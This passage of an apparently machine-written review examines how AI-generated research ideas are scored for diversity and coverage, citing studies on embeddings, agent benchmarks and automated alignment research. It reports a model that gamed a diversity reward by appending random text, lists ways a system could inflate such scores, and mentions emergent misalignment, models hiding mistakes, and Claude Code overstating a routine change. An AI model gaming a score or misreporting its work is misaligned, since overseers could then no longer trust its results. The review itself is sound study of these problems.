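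Counting clusters of embeddings is no more reliable. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of time metaphors, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on 2,150 metaphors from that study and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters. Yet 90.2% of those metaphors mentioned a river and only 3.3% involved weaving.

### Do people agree with the scores?

Some evidence is more favourable. In their study of groups of agents, Chen, Tong and colleagues found that the Vendi Score agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time. This result is less impressive if the sets of ideas differed greatly in variety, since almost any measure can distinguish a very repetitive set from a very varied one.

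*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with groupings made by people. The texts were one-sentence hypotheses about everyday puzzles, such as why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. For each of two puzzles, the researchers drew 20 hypotheses from each of five sources, making ten batches. Three annotators who didn't know the sources grouped hypotheses that were the same or very similar.

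The study's main score is a version of Rao's quadratic entropy in which extra distance counts for less once two texts are already far apart. The table gives averages over the two puzzles, with the scores relative to people working alone:

| Source of 20 hypotheses | Groups found by annotators | Groups, relative | Vendi Score, relative | Main score, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
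| GPT-5.4 alone | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Ten other models with personas | 7.2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| People who first saw GPT-5.4's ideas | 7.7 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| People who first saw the ten models' ideas | 8.5 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Across the ten batches, the main score and the Vendi Score each had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of groups. The share of distinct two-word phrases, which measures only wording, had a correlation of 0.39. This is good evidence that embeddings can capture differences in content as well as wording, at least in short texts.

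Ten batches is a small sample, and a correlation of 0.92 from ten independent points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.98. Four of the five sources also averaged between 7 and 9 groups, so only one source differed much from the others. The scores clearly showed GPT-5.4's repetition, but they put people working alone slightly ahead of people who had seen GPT-5.4's ideas, while the annotators put them slightly behind. Comparisons between research agents often involve differences this small.

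These results are compatible with similarity performing poorly on single pairs. A score for a set averages over many pairs (190 for 20 hypotheses), so random errors tend to cancel. Errors don't cancel this way in a count of near-duplicates, because one false match is enough to remove an idea.

### The size of the gap between people and AI

Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects one source more than another. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that embeddings exaggerate the difference in diversity between people's ideas and AI's, because people word the same idea in many ways, while a language model describes different products in similar terms. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit to get fitter had a similarity of only 0.37, about half that of GPT-4o's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope.

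The study therefore sorted fitness ideas into categories, and the size of the gap still depended on the measure. These are averages for random groups of ten people or ten GPT-4o sessions without personas, with ten ideas each:

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories used, out of 28 | 26.3 | 18.8 | 29% |
| Combinations of categories | 59.2 | 39.5 | 33% |
| Dimensions on which two ideas differ, out of 3 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 15% |

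With all 990 ideas from each source, the shortfall in combinations grows to 57%. The standardised gap was two to three times as large on embeddings as on the category measures, though every measure ranked the sources in the same order. Part of the larger gap on embeddings could be statistical. A standardised gap is the difference between sources divided by the spread of the scores, so a less noisy measure gives a larger gap even without bias.

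The categories may also understate diversity. The study assigned a portable dumbbell set to strength, convenience and traditional equipment. A travel set of resistance bands could reasonably get the same three labels, so the two products would count as one combination.

In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the Vendi Score slightly understated the gap between AI and human ideas. Human annotators found 76% fewer groups among GPT-5.4's hypotheses than among people's, while the Vendi Score was 69% lower. This may be because one-sentence hypotheses leave less room for differences in style than free descriptions of products. Researchers therefore can't correct embedding scores by assuming that they always exaggerate the gap, and have to measure the bias for each kind of text.

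### Comparing the structure of ideas

A more detailed approach compares how ideas work. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to break each idea into purposes, mechanisms and implementations, and to mark its core purpose and mechanism. For example, two ideas for washing clothes with less water might have similar implementations because both use microbubbles. Their core mechanisms still differ if the bubbles float dirt away in one and ultrasound makes them scrub it off in the other.

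StructSim embeds these components separately and groups similar ones into shared concepts. It then compares two ideas at each level and combines the results:

similarity = 0.2 × purpose + 0.4 × mechanism + 0.3 × implementation + 0.1 × links between levels

Within each level, core components get 1.25 times the weight of the others. The researchers chose these weights to reflect what they considered important and don't claim they are optimal.

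Twelve people with engineering experience tested the method on four design problems, such as a measuring cup for blind people. In one test, they saw an idea and two variants and chose which variant was more similar to the idea. StructSim matched the majority choice 87.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the best embedding method and 52.4% for an ordinary embedding of the whole text. The 31% improvement that Yang and colleagues report is therefore a gain of 31 percentage points over the best embedding method.

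The results depended heavily on what separated the two variants:

| What made one variant more similar to the original | StructSim | Whole-text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Same core mechanism; both variants had a new implementation | 92% | 94% |
| Same core mechanism; the other variant kept the implementation | 94% | 81% |
| Same core mechanism; the other variant kept the supporting parts | 97% | 79% |
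| Same core mechanism and same implementation; the other changed both | 85% | 60% |
| Same supporting parts; both variants kept the core mechanism | 81% | 5% |
| Same implementation; both variants kept the core mechanism | 69% | 3% |

Scores of 3% and 5% are far worse than guessing, partly because the researchers had a language model write the more similar variant in very different words and the less similar one in words that echoed the original. The result shows that wording can outweigh a difference in implementation, but not how often the two conflict in ordinary ideas. The test also favours StructSim, because the variants differ along the same lines that the method separates.

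The embedding did much better when the core mechanism changed, which is somewhat reassuring for counting broad research approaches. It is less reassuring for counting variations on one approach, where StructSim was also weakest. StructSim often put different implementations in the same concept group, so it still has the problem of deciding when two things are the same.

A second test used ideas without deliberately altered wording. Each method started with 40 ideas and picked ten more from a pool of 60 to add as much variety as possible. Among ideas that only one method picked, the experts rated StructSim's choices an average of 3.37 out of 5 for novelty and the embedding's choices 2.12. The embedding method repeatedly picked the idea farthest from its nearest neighbour, which may reward odd wording as much as a new approach. The test included no random selection for comparison, so the embedding's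 choices may have been better or worse than chance.

Using GPT-5.5 to judge novelty directly gave results between the two. Its picks averaged 2.86 to 2.94, compared with 3.21 for all of StructSim's picks, and the differences were not significant. StructSim's clearest advantage over a direct judge may be practical, since it analyses each idea once and can then compare any pair without calling the language model again.

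### When a language model labels language-model ideas

Many of these checks depend on language models, so they risk being circular. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o both generated ideas and assigned all the ideas to categories. The main findings held when Gemini did the sorting instead, but the two models may share biases in how they group ideas.

Tests that use embeddings can be circular too. In their clustering version of the null, Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embeddings to decide which ideas were different and to measure how different they were. Similarity identified the same-idea pair 78% of the time in this version, compared with 73% using Claude's labels. The researchers give more weight to the labels because the circular test made similarity look more accurate.

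They also argue that it is safer to have a language model name what a metaphor compares time to than to have it rate how similar two texts are. Any reader can check the named comparison, whereas similarity ratings can change with the prompt and may favour text like the model's own. When a second copy of Claude labelled 100 of the time metaphors from the text alone, its main label always matched one of the original labels. But two copies of one model can make the same mistake, so this shows consistency more than accuracy. Labels for research ideas are harder to check, because it takes expertise to decide whether two training methods work in the same way.

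Circularity does the most harm when it affects human and AI ideas differently. Suppose 20 people and 20 sessions of a model each propose a different idea. A labeller influenced by phrasing might count 18 distinct ideas in the human texts, where the wording varies, and only 12 in the AI texts, where it is more uniform. The AI set would then appear to contain a third fewer ideas than the human set, although both contain 20. The overall kappa could still be acceptable, so researchers should report agreement with human labels separately for each source.

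### What a validation would collect

Schaeffer and colleagues propose collecting human judgements of similarity on matched sets of responses and testing which automatic measure predicts them best. They describe earlier work that did parts of this. In a 2021 experiment by Tevet and Berant, they report, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of content diversity but still did worse than human raters. They also cite NoveltyBench, a benchmark with a classifier trained on human judgements of which answers are equivalent. The classifier ranked an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one 81% of the time.

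A comparison of human and AI research ideas would need to match them on topic, format, length and number per topic. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's experiment comes close, but its AI proposals were longer, and its 49 human ideas give only about 21 pairs of human ideas per topic. Researchers collecting a larger set would also have to make sure that people wrote the human ideas. The fitness study dropped 22 of its 121 participants, mostly or entirely for spending more than a tenth of the session on other screens.

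Experts who don't know the ideas' sources would then judge whether ideas share a problem and, separately, whether they share a method. Judging pairs one at a time is slow, since 200 ideas form 19,900 pairs. Sorting a batch of 20 into groups, as Nguyen and colleagues' annotators did, judges all 190 of its pairs at once. Several experts should sort each batch, because their disagreements limit how closely any automatic score can match their judgments. Some batches should differ only slightly in diversity, since those are the hardest to rank.

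Researchers could use half of the topics to choose an embedding model and a threshold, and the other half to test them. They should report how often the threshold merges different ideas and how often it misses repeated ones, with separate rates for human and AI ideas. When they count the distinct ideas among thousands of new ones, they could then include a range that reflects both kinds of error.

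## Does a higher diversity score go with better research?

Trying several research directions is a hedge against not knowing which one will work. Suppose each direction has a 10% chance of success. With ten independent directions, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ = 0.65

If ten attempts each have a 10% chance of success but all succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is still 10%. However, a team that spreads out may have to include weaker directions. If this cuts the chance per direction to 3%, ten independent directions have a 26% chance of producing at least one success.

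That is better than ten attempts that all succeed or fail together, but worse than ten variations on a good method if each has an independent 10% chance of success. Diversity therefore helps most when similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and only if it doesn't lower quality too much.

Diversity can make at least one success more likely without raising the average number of successes. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each produce one success on average, whether or not they are independent, but independent attempts are much less likely to produce none than attempts that all succeed or fail together. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a study of language models that prove theorems, found that models drawing on a wider range of proof steps and earlier results generally did better with 256 attempts per theorem but worse with one.

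Training a model to improve its average result can make its ideas less diverse. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed improvements to two AI training procedures, and a program ran the experiments. When the researchers used the results to train one of the models, its average idea got better but its best idea did not, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

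Narrowing isn't always a mistake. In an evolutionary search from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best recipe for teaching a small model mathematics by tuning one early discovery. The recipe reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting code and 68.8% for the best student solution in a Stanford course that used the same problem.

### Varied plans in machine learning competitions

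In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do better when their initial plans are more varied. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each one, an agent writes code to train a model on the supplied data, and it earns a medal if the model's predictions on a hidden test set score high enough by the standards of the original human competition.

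The agents start by drafting up to five plans. The researchers identified the type of model in each plan, such as decision trees or a convolutional neural network (often used for images), and calculated the Shannon entropy of the types. They did this for about 11,000 task attempts by six language models in two kinds of agent framework.

Entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of tasks on which an agent won a medal, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in that share. The correlation was 0.66 with the agent's percentile among human competitors and 0.72 with a score scaled so that the lowest human result is 0 and the highest is 1.

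Differences in model ability could explain much of this correlation. OpenAI's o3 and its two gpt-oss models had more varied plans and more medals than the other three models. A more capable model may propose a wider range of methods and also write better code. The runs behind the correlation are also not independent, because they repeat only 12 combinations of model and framework.

Another weakness of the entropy is that it pools the plans from all 75 tasks. If an agent drafted five identical plans for every task, but used decision trees for half of the tasks and convolutional networks for the rest, its entropy would be 1 bit, although it never tried two approaches to the same task. The researchers also counted the types of model within each task, which avoids this problem. The three stronger models averaged 3.5 types in their first five plans and the weaker ones 2.8, but ability could explain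 that difference too.

### Asking agents for similar ideas

To separate the effects of diversity and ability, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the same model. They ran DeepSeek R1 ten times on each of 22 tasks, with two search methods: greedy search, which builds on the best solution so far, and Monte Carlo tree search, which also tries less explored options.

The normal instructions encourage variety by showing the agent its earlier drafts, asking for plans of increasing complexity, and telling it to vary its approach. The low-diversity version dropped the last two and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. The plans became less varied, as intended. The share of tasks whose first five plans used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

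| Measure | Greedy, normal | Greedy, low diversity | Tree search, normal | Tree search, low diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medal rate | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Normalised score | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Percentile among people | 64 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Elo rating (from head-to-head results) | 1004 | 998 | 1017 | 982 |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and 8.4 with tree search. The researchers estimate that two competitions account for about half of that decline. Both involved text normalisation, converting written text such as "3 km" into the words a person would say. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to try.

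Failed submissions may also explain nearly all of the drop in the normalised score. Assuming failed attempts scored zero, the average score per valid submission fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 with greedy search and from 0.93 to 0.91 with tree search. Diversity seems to have helped mainly by giving agents a plan they could carry out. This benefit should shrink as models get better at coding, and DeepSeek R1 is nearly two years old. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect the choice of ideas to matter more then for exploring possible solutions, but their experiment couldn't test this.

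Another test suggests that encouraging varied ideas added little. The researchers removed all three forms of encouragement from the greedy agent but did not ask it for similar ideas, and tried five settings for the randomness of the model's output. The medal rate was between 44% and 46% at every setting, about the same as with the normal instructions. The loss in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the request for similar ideas. That request may also have done harm in other ways, such as by discouraging agents from abandoning a failed plan.

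### From competitions to open research

A Kaggle competition supplies the question, the data and a score within hours, whereas a researcher has to choose the question and may wait months to find out whether the answer matters. The plans on MLE-bench differed mainly in which well-known type of model they used, so even a very varied set could contain nothing new. Medals can also depend on tiny improvements, since the bronze-medal score was within 3% of the best score in about 30% of the competitions.

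Searching too narrowly may also be a problem in open research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the questions behind two AI papers. They committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, despite a required minimum of early exploration. They produced some minor findings but didn't substantively answer either question. Two projects are too few to show whether a broader search would have succeeded.

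Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, used tasks somewhat closer to research than Kaggle competitions. Six kinds of agent tried to improve published code for 18 machine learning problems, such as making a model forget part of its training data. Each had 100 steps per run, and all 324 runs used GPT-5.4, so differences between language models couldn't affect the comparison. The researchers embedded the code at every step and compared several diversity scores with the final improvement:

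| Measure of the code an agent tried | Rank correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct clusters, relative to valid steps | 0.012 |
| Average distance from the centroid | 0.094 |
| Farthest distance from the starting code | 0.115 |
| Participation ratio | −0.140 |

The agents that did best tended to move far from the starting code in a few consistent directions, but these correlations are weak. Only the last two correlations are statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for the study's twelve measures. The correlations also pool tasks whose average improvement ranged from about 0.01 to 0.9, and these differences could hide an effect within individual tasks. *ROAR* (2026) likewise found no significant trend between score and code diversity among the best solutions to two optimization problems.

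The value of a broad search also depended on the task. A greedy agent, which kept a change only if it improved the score, improved scores by an average of 0.192, almost the same as the best tree-search agent's 0.193. The greedy agent ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth where they rarely did. A new agent that started greedily and branched out when progress stalled averaged 0.208. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks into these groups after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. But it is what we would expect, because variations on one method are enough when each has an independent chance of working.

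Mixing models is another way to hedge when nobody knows which model suits the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team made up of copies of one model scored zero on at least one task. A team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never scored zero, although its overall score was only comparable to the best single-model team's. In a controlled comparison on three tasks, mixing models raised the quality score by 0.188 (confidence interval 0.073 to 0.299). Assigning directions to agents may help in a similar way, as it seemed to in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

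### Plans that were more varied and slightly better

Diversity and quality can also rise together. Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Liberates*, trained language models to write research plans from the papers that a published paper cites. A larger model wrote 120,000 example plans of two kinds, both organised around the same eight stages, from gathering evidence to presenting a result:

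- For "Hindsight" plans, the larger model also saw a summary of the published paper and reconstructed a path to it.
- For "Foresight" plans, it saw only the cited papers and proposed a new direction.

The researchers trained eight open models on each kind of plan and on both together. The trained models saw only the cited papers, and wrote five plans for each of 100 sets. One might expect open-ended Foresight training to produce more varied plans, but Hindsight training did so for all eight models and by all four measures of diversity. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

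| Training | Average cosine similarity of five plans | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | Quality, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.932 | 0.244 | 2.42 |
| Foresight | 0.872 | 0.292 | 2.48 |
| Both | 0.842 | 0.223 | 2.51 |
| Hindsight | 0.778 | 0.156 | 2.53 |

Foresight training made the plans more varied by embedding similarity but less varied in wording. The other two measures also showed a small loss of diversity for this model.

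The gain in quality is small. A language model scored the plans on eight criteria, including novelty and feasibility. In an earlier check on 100 plans, it had agreed with three human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Qwen3-32B scored 0.05 points higher with Hindsight than with Foresight (the 2.0% gain that the paper reports), and the other seven models scored 0.01 to 0.03 points higher. Four of the eight models scored slightly higher when trained on both kinds of plan than with Hindsight alone.

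Mooney and colleagues also gave plans to a coding agent, which wrote a program and a short paper for each. Hindsight plans led to the best results on all three criteria, but the test covered only five sets of cited papers.

Both kinds of plan followed the eight stages, so structure alone can't explain the difference, despite the paper's title. Mooney and colleagues suggest that Hindsight examples were more varied because each led to a different real paper, while Foresight examples all reflected one model's tendencies. Formatting may also have contributed, because the instructions for Foresight plans fixed most of the section headings, whereas Hindsight plans took theirs from an outline supplied for each plan. Qwen3-32B's Hindsight plans were also more repetitive than its Foresight plans and about 20–25% longer.

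The study shows that one kind of training can raise both scores. It doesn't show that more diverse plans lead to better research, because nobody varied diversity separately or compared the best result from a varied set with the best from a repetitive one. The same limitation applies to *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, where training raised both originality and the spread of ideas over research paradigms. By contrast, in Chen and colleagues' study of groups of agents, stronger models wrote better proposals but added less and less diversity.

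### When the score becomes a target

A diversity score is less informative once a system has been trained or selected to raise it. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model solving school mathematics problems earned rewards for correct final answers and for responses that differed from each other. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. Giving more credit to responses that resembled the question didn't fix this, because the model switched to random text loosely related to the question. The problem didn't occur when another model judged the whole response.

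A system that proposes research ideas could raise its diversity score in at least three ways without searching more widely. One is to reword its ideas. For example, a prompt to write like a poet tripled the participation ratio of metaphors without clearly increasing the number of ideas.

Adding far-fetched ideas can also raise a diversity score. A set of 100 copies of one idea has a Vendi Score of 1. Replacing ten of the copies with ten unrelated pieces of nonsense raises the score to 1.74 and the count of distinct ideas from 1 to 11.

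Quotas are a third way to get a high diversity score from similar ideas. A system that has to propose something in each of eight method families can make eight versions of one method, each with a token step from a different family. A labeller might then put each version in a different category and report the maximum entropy, although all eight depend on the same mechanism.

A quality floor guards against nonsense by counting only ideas that meet a minimum standard. In the example, removing the ten far-fetched ideas returns the Vendi Score to 1. Reporting the score with and without the floor would show how much of the diversity came from unusable ideas. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) found that such a rule also helps in training. Rewarding diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, made responses much longer and performance much worse. A length penalty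 shortened the responses, but performance was still poor. Rewarding diversity only among correct answers avoided both problems. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a similar rule for open-ended requests, with extra penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting.

Research ideas can't be checked against known correct answers, so someone has to decide what minimum standard they should meet. *IDEAgent* (2026) argues that systems should pursue quality and diversity together, because pursuing only quality often leads to near-identical ideas, while pursuing only diversity often leads to many that are trivial, unsound or unclear. But a minimum standard based on how promising an idea looks could remove the unusual ideas that a diversity score is meant to find, since scientists tend to prefer hypotheses like their own. A safer standard would require only that an idea be coherent,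 relevant and testable.

Reworded ideas and token variations can pass such a floor, so experts also need to read a sample. They could take 20 random ideas from before the optimization and 20 from after it, and group them by method without knowing which are which. If the later ideas have a higher embedding score but don't fall into more groups, the system has probably changed only its wording. For quotas, the experts could read a few ideas from each category and judge whether the main experiment would be different. A small sample is enough to detect widespread padding. If a fifth of the ideas are padding, a random sample of 20 has only about a 1% chance of containing none. The experts' judgements should stay out of the system's training, or it may learn to satisfy them too, as the mathematics model did with the relevance check.

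## What does a coverage measure miss by construction?

A coverage measure first replaces each idea with something simpler, such as a category label or a list of numbers, and then calculates a score from the replacements. Anything lost in the first step can't affect the score. If φ(x) is the category or point that stands for idea x, and R is the reference set, then

score = F(φ(x₁), φ(x₂), …, φ(xₙ); R)

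If two ideas x and y have φ(x) = φ(y), swapping one for the other leaves the score unchanged for any formula F, including entropy, the Vendi Score, and a simple count of categories.

Suppose each of the four kinds of remedy for sycophancy contains ten quite different approaches. A set with one approach of each kind covers all four categories but only four of the 40 approaches. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 such sets, and they all get the same perfect coverage score. Better labelling wouldn't help, since every label is already correct. Finer categories would separate some of the approaches, but the measure would still miss differences within each new category.

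Two ideas seldom have exactly the same embedding, but in practice a coverage measure misses a difference in method if it changes the embedding less than rewording the idea would.

The reference set causes a separate loss, because an idea outside R adds nothing to coverage, however good the idea is.

### Reaching the topics but not the approaches

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents literature that ended in 2025 and compared the agents' research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. They tagged both groups by task and method. In automated research, they compared 1,136 human papers with as many proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents had assigned topics and could read proposals from an earlier round. Their proposals used 192 task tags and 220 method tags, compared with 200 and 268 for the human papers. By either count, the agents covered most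 of the field.

They combined the tags differently, however. The proposals used more distinct pairs of task and method than the papers did (3,441 against 2,871), but reached only about half of the human pairs, weighted by how often people used them. A language model then judged whether ideas agreed on more specific points, this time using 300 proposals from the same setup:

| What had to match | Human papers matched by another human paper | Human papers matched by an AI proposal |
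|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 3.1% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 4.2% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0% |

The AI proposals shared an approach with three of the 1,136 papers. Part of the gap comes from the size of the pools, since each human paper had 1,135 other papers to match but only 300 proposals. Pool size probably isn't the main reason, because when Zhong and colleagues enlarged simpler sets of proposals to the size of the human literature, matches increased slowly and levelled off far below the human rate. The human column is also a reason for caution, because even people working in one field seldom arrive at the same approach.

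One example in the study involves "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many components. Fetching those components from slow memory causes delays. The method in a human-written paper retrains the part of the model that picks components so that it reuses recent ones. The method in an AI proposal leaves the model unchanged, predicts which components it will need and fetches them early. A taxonomy of problems would put both ideas in one category, and either idea alone would count as covering it.

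### Ideas outside the human reference

Some ideas are missing from a reference set because nobody had proposed them when it was compiled. In the corpus behind *The Alien Space of Science*, 58% of the three-concept combinations in papers from 2025 had not appeared in any earlier paper. An AI system would have received no credit for proposing any of them if its coverage had been measured against a reference set compiled at the end of 2024.

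Some ideas are missing from the literature because people tried them and published nothing. An AI-generated idea in a region with no published work could be a discovery or a method that several laboratories have already abandoned, and no one can tell which from the published record.

The list of problems used to measure coverage can also omit a whole problem. Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, all with public benchmarks. They point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. Agents that work by improving a score have no score to improve for these failures. For example, a team could cover all ten listed problems without producing any ideas about a model that starts hiding its mistakes only after several days of independent work.

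Ideas outside the reference could also be worse on average, in which case leaving them out would cost less. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other group's work. The reviewers rated how likely each project was to succeed, here converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Expected success | With a counterpart | Without a counterpart |
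|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals | 54.2 | 46.6 |

The AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, which suggests that most of them were not overlooked opportunities. With 48 proposals in that group, a few could still be excellent despite the low average, and reviewers may have marked some down for being unfamiliar. The human papers with no AI counterpart, shown in the top row, matter more for judging what AI systems miss. They scored no lower than the others, whereas customers liked human product ideas less when they were far from GPT-4's.

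### New categories and "other"

A taxonomy can include an "other" category for ideas that fit nowhere else, but the coverage score treats everything in that category as one kind of idea. Twenty ideas under "other" count the same whether they are all versions of one method or each the beginning of a new field.

Emergent misalignment shows how quickly a list of research categories can go out of date. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, for example by giving harmful advice or resisting shutdown. Arb Research's 2025 review of AI safety describes this as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. A taxonomy from the year before would have had no category for it. If an AI system had proposed the first experiment on it in 2024, a labeller would have marked the proposal as "other", or as "fine-tuning" if they had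 to choose a named category.

A taxonomy can still lack categories after being tested on existing papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* gave labellers an "other" option while its categories were still in draft, which is a good way to find gaps. But all 150 test papers were human work, so the test could not have revealed a kind of idea that only AI systems propose.

Reporting the size of the "other" category and having people read the ideas in it would reveal some new categories, but would miss ideas that a labeller had forced into an existing one.

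### Ideas the generator never produces

Good-Turing and Chao1 use the ideas that have appeared only once or twice to estimate what has not yet appeared, so they cannot account for ideas that have no chance of appearing.

If an idea has probability p of appearing in each draw, the chance that it is missing after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. An idea with a probability of 1 in 200 has less than a 1% chance of being missing after 1,000 draws. At 1 in a million, the chance is 99.9%, and at zero it is 100% for any number of draws. A flat accumulation curve therefore shows that one generator would produce few new ideas if it continued to be used in the same way.

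*The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that an observed catalogue "looks like the world itself", so people easily assume that types they haven't seen don't exist. In one of its examples, the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample of words. Such a sample can help estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used in the surviving works, but it contains no information about the vocabulary of a language he had never encountered.

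The Claude experiment with 273 research concepts gives a rough idea of how much a coverage measure can miss. Claude chose three concepts in each of 300 independent sessions and never chose 188 of them, whereas random choice would have missed about ten. The researchers could count the missing concepts only because they had supplied the whole list. Someone who asked Claude for ideas without such a list would see only the 85 concepts it used and might reasonably think they nearly exhausted the subject.

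### When the labeller and the generator ignore the same distinction

Suppose an AI agent thinks of remedies for sycophancy mainly in terms of training algorithms. It proposes eight methods that use eight different algorithms, but all of them reward the model for contradicting a user who is wrong. None uses the different principle of rewarding the model for giving the same answer whether or not the user states an opinion. If the labeller also sorts methods by algorithm, the eight ideas fill eight categories, and the report shows full coverage even though there is no category for the second principle.

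This can happen even if the labeller is a different model, because both models may have learned the field's usual categories. The link is more direct in Chen and colleagues' study, because the agents that proposed methods read the same literature survey that another agent used to derive the list of method families. The agents were therefore less likely to propose a method missing from the survey, and such a method had no category of its own. The narrowing measured within those families is still informative, but an even spread across them would be weak evidence that the agents had covered all possible methods.

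### Many topics, one assumption

Ideas about different subjects can depend on the same belief. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether. A survey of their work by topic could have shown that optics, electricity and astronomy were well covered without revealing that much of the work might rest on this one mistaken belief.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this concern to AI safety. It considers a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is safe. Somebody then has to combine the results of many papers into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't pursuing a hidden goal.

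In one example, agents write ten papers that each give evidence of safety. Taken as independent evidence, the papers make danger look very unlikely. But all ten might assume the "persona selection model", a theory of how AI agents behave, and all ten could be wrong if that theory is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If every error comes from the shared theory, the chance is one in five. Even if the theory accounts for only half of each paper's risk, the chance is still about one in ten. The papers could cover ten different topics in all three cases, so a topic score would be the same.

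Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents' shared weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research methods that many papers share. Human research has all of these problems to some degree. The argument that AI research will be worse rests mainly on how the agents are built and how much they can write, rather than on measured errors.

Comparing papers two at a time may miss dependencies among larger groups. If two coins are tossed and a third is set to heads when they match and tails when they don't, any two of the three coins are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on each other in this way without any correlation between pairs. The dependencies can also change. For example, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out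 would become unreliable at once.

Asking experts whether the research looks broad enough does not fully solve the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems trained on the experts' answers would learn to reproduce those flaws. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a bad assumption, as they did with the aether. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, the error might be discovered only after deployment.

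### Kinds of claim, and work that never happens

A topic measure also does not capture what an idea asserts about its topic. Suppose four projects are about the same training method. The first has the hypothesis that the method reduces sycophancy, and the second that it has no effect. The third is a replication of a published result, and the fourth is an attempt to prove that no method of this type can work. Their embeddings may be close together, so a set containing only the first kind of project would look about as complete as one containing all four. The missing null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found are a real example.

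A measure of topic coverage can also miss the kind of change an idea makes. The human ideas in *Measuring the Gap* were far more likely than the models' to replace one component with another or to separate two entangled mechanisms. Both kinds of change can be made in almost any topic, so a list of topics would not show that the models rarely proposed them.

Finally, a list of ideas doesn't show which ones anybody pursued. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) studied coding agents that repeatedly tried to improve machine learning models for scientific problems. The agents had varied ideas in early rounds, but once something worked, they turned to exhaustively tuning its settings and combining several trained models.

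Suppose an agent proposes eight directions and runs 200 experiments, with 193 on one of them and one on each of the others. The effective number of directions is 8 if we count proposals, but 1.2 if we count experiments. Weighting each direction by the experiments or computing time spent on it would give a better picture of the research. Someone still has to decide what counts as a direction, though, and the agents' own descriptions are unreliable. For example, Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

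### Estimating how many ideas are missing from both lists

Comparing two lists can give an estimate of how many ideas neither contains. This is the mark-and-recapture method that Meincke and colleagues used for product ideas. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the first list's share of all ideas. This gives

total = (ideas on list 1 × ideas on list 2) / ideas on both

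Suppose one run of a model finds 60 ideas. The table compares it with a second run of the same model and with a human team:

| Second list | Ideas on it | In common with the first run | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the model | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| A human team | 50 | 15 | 200 |

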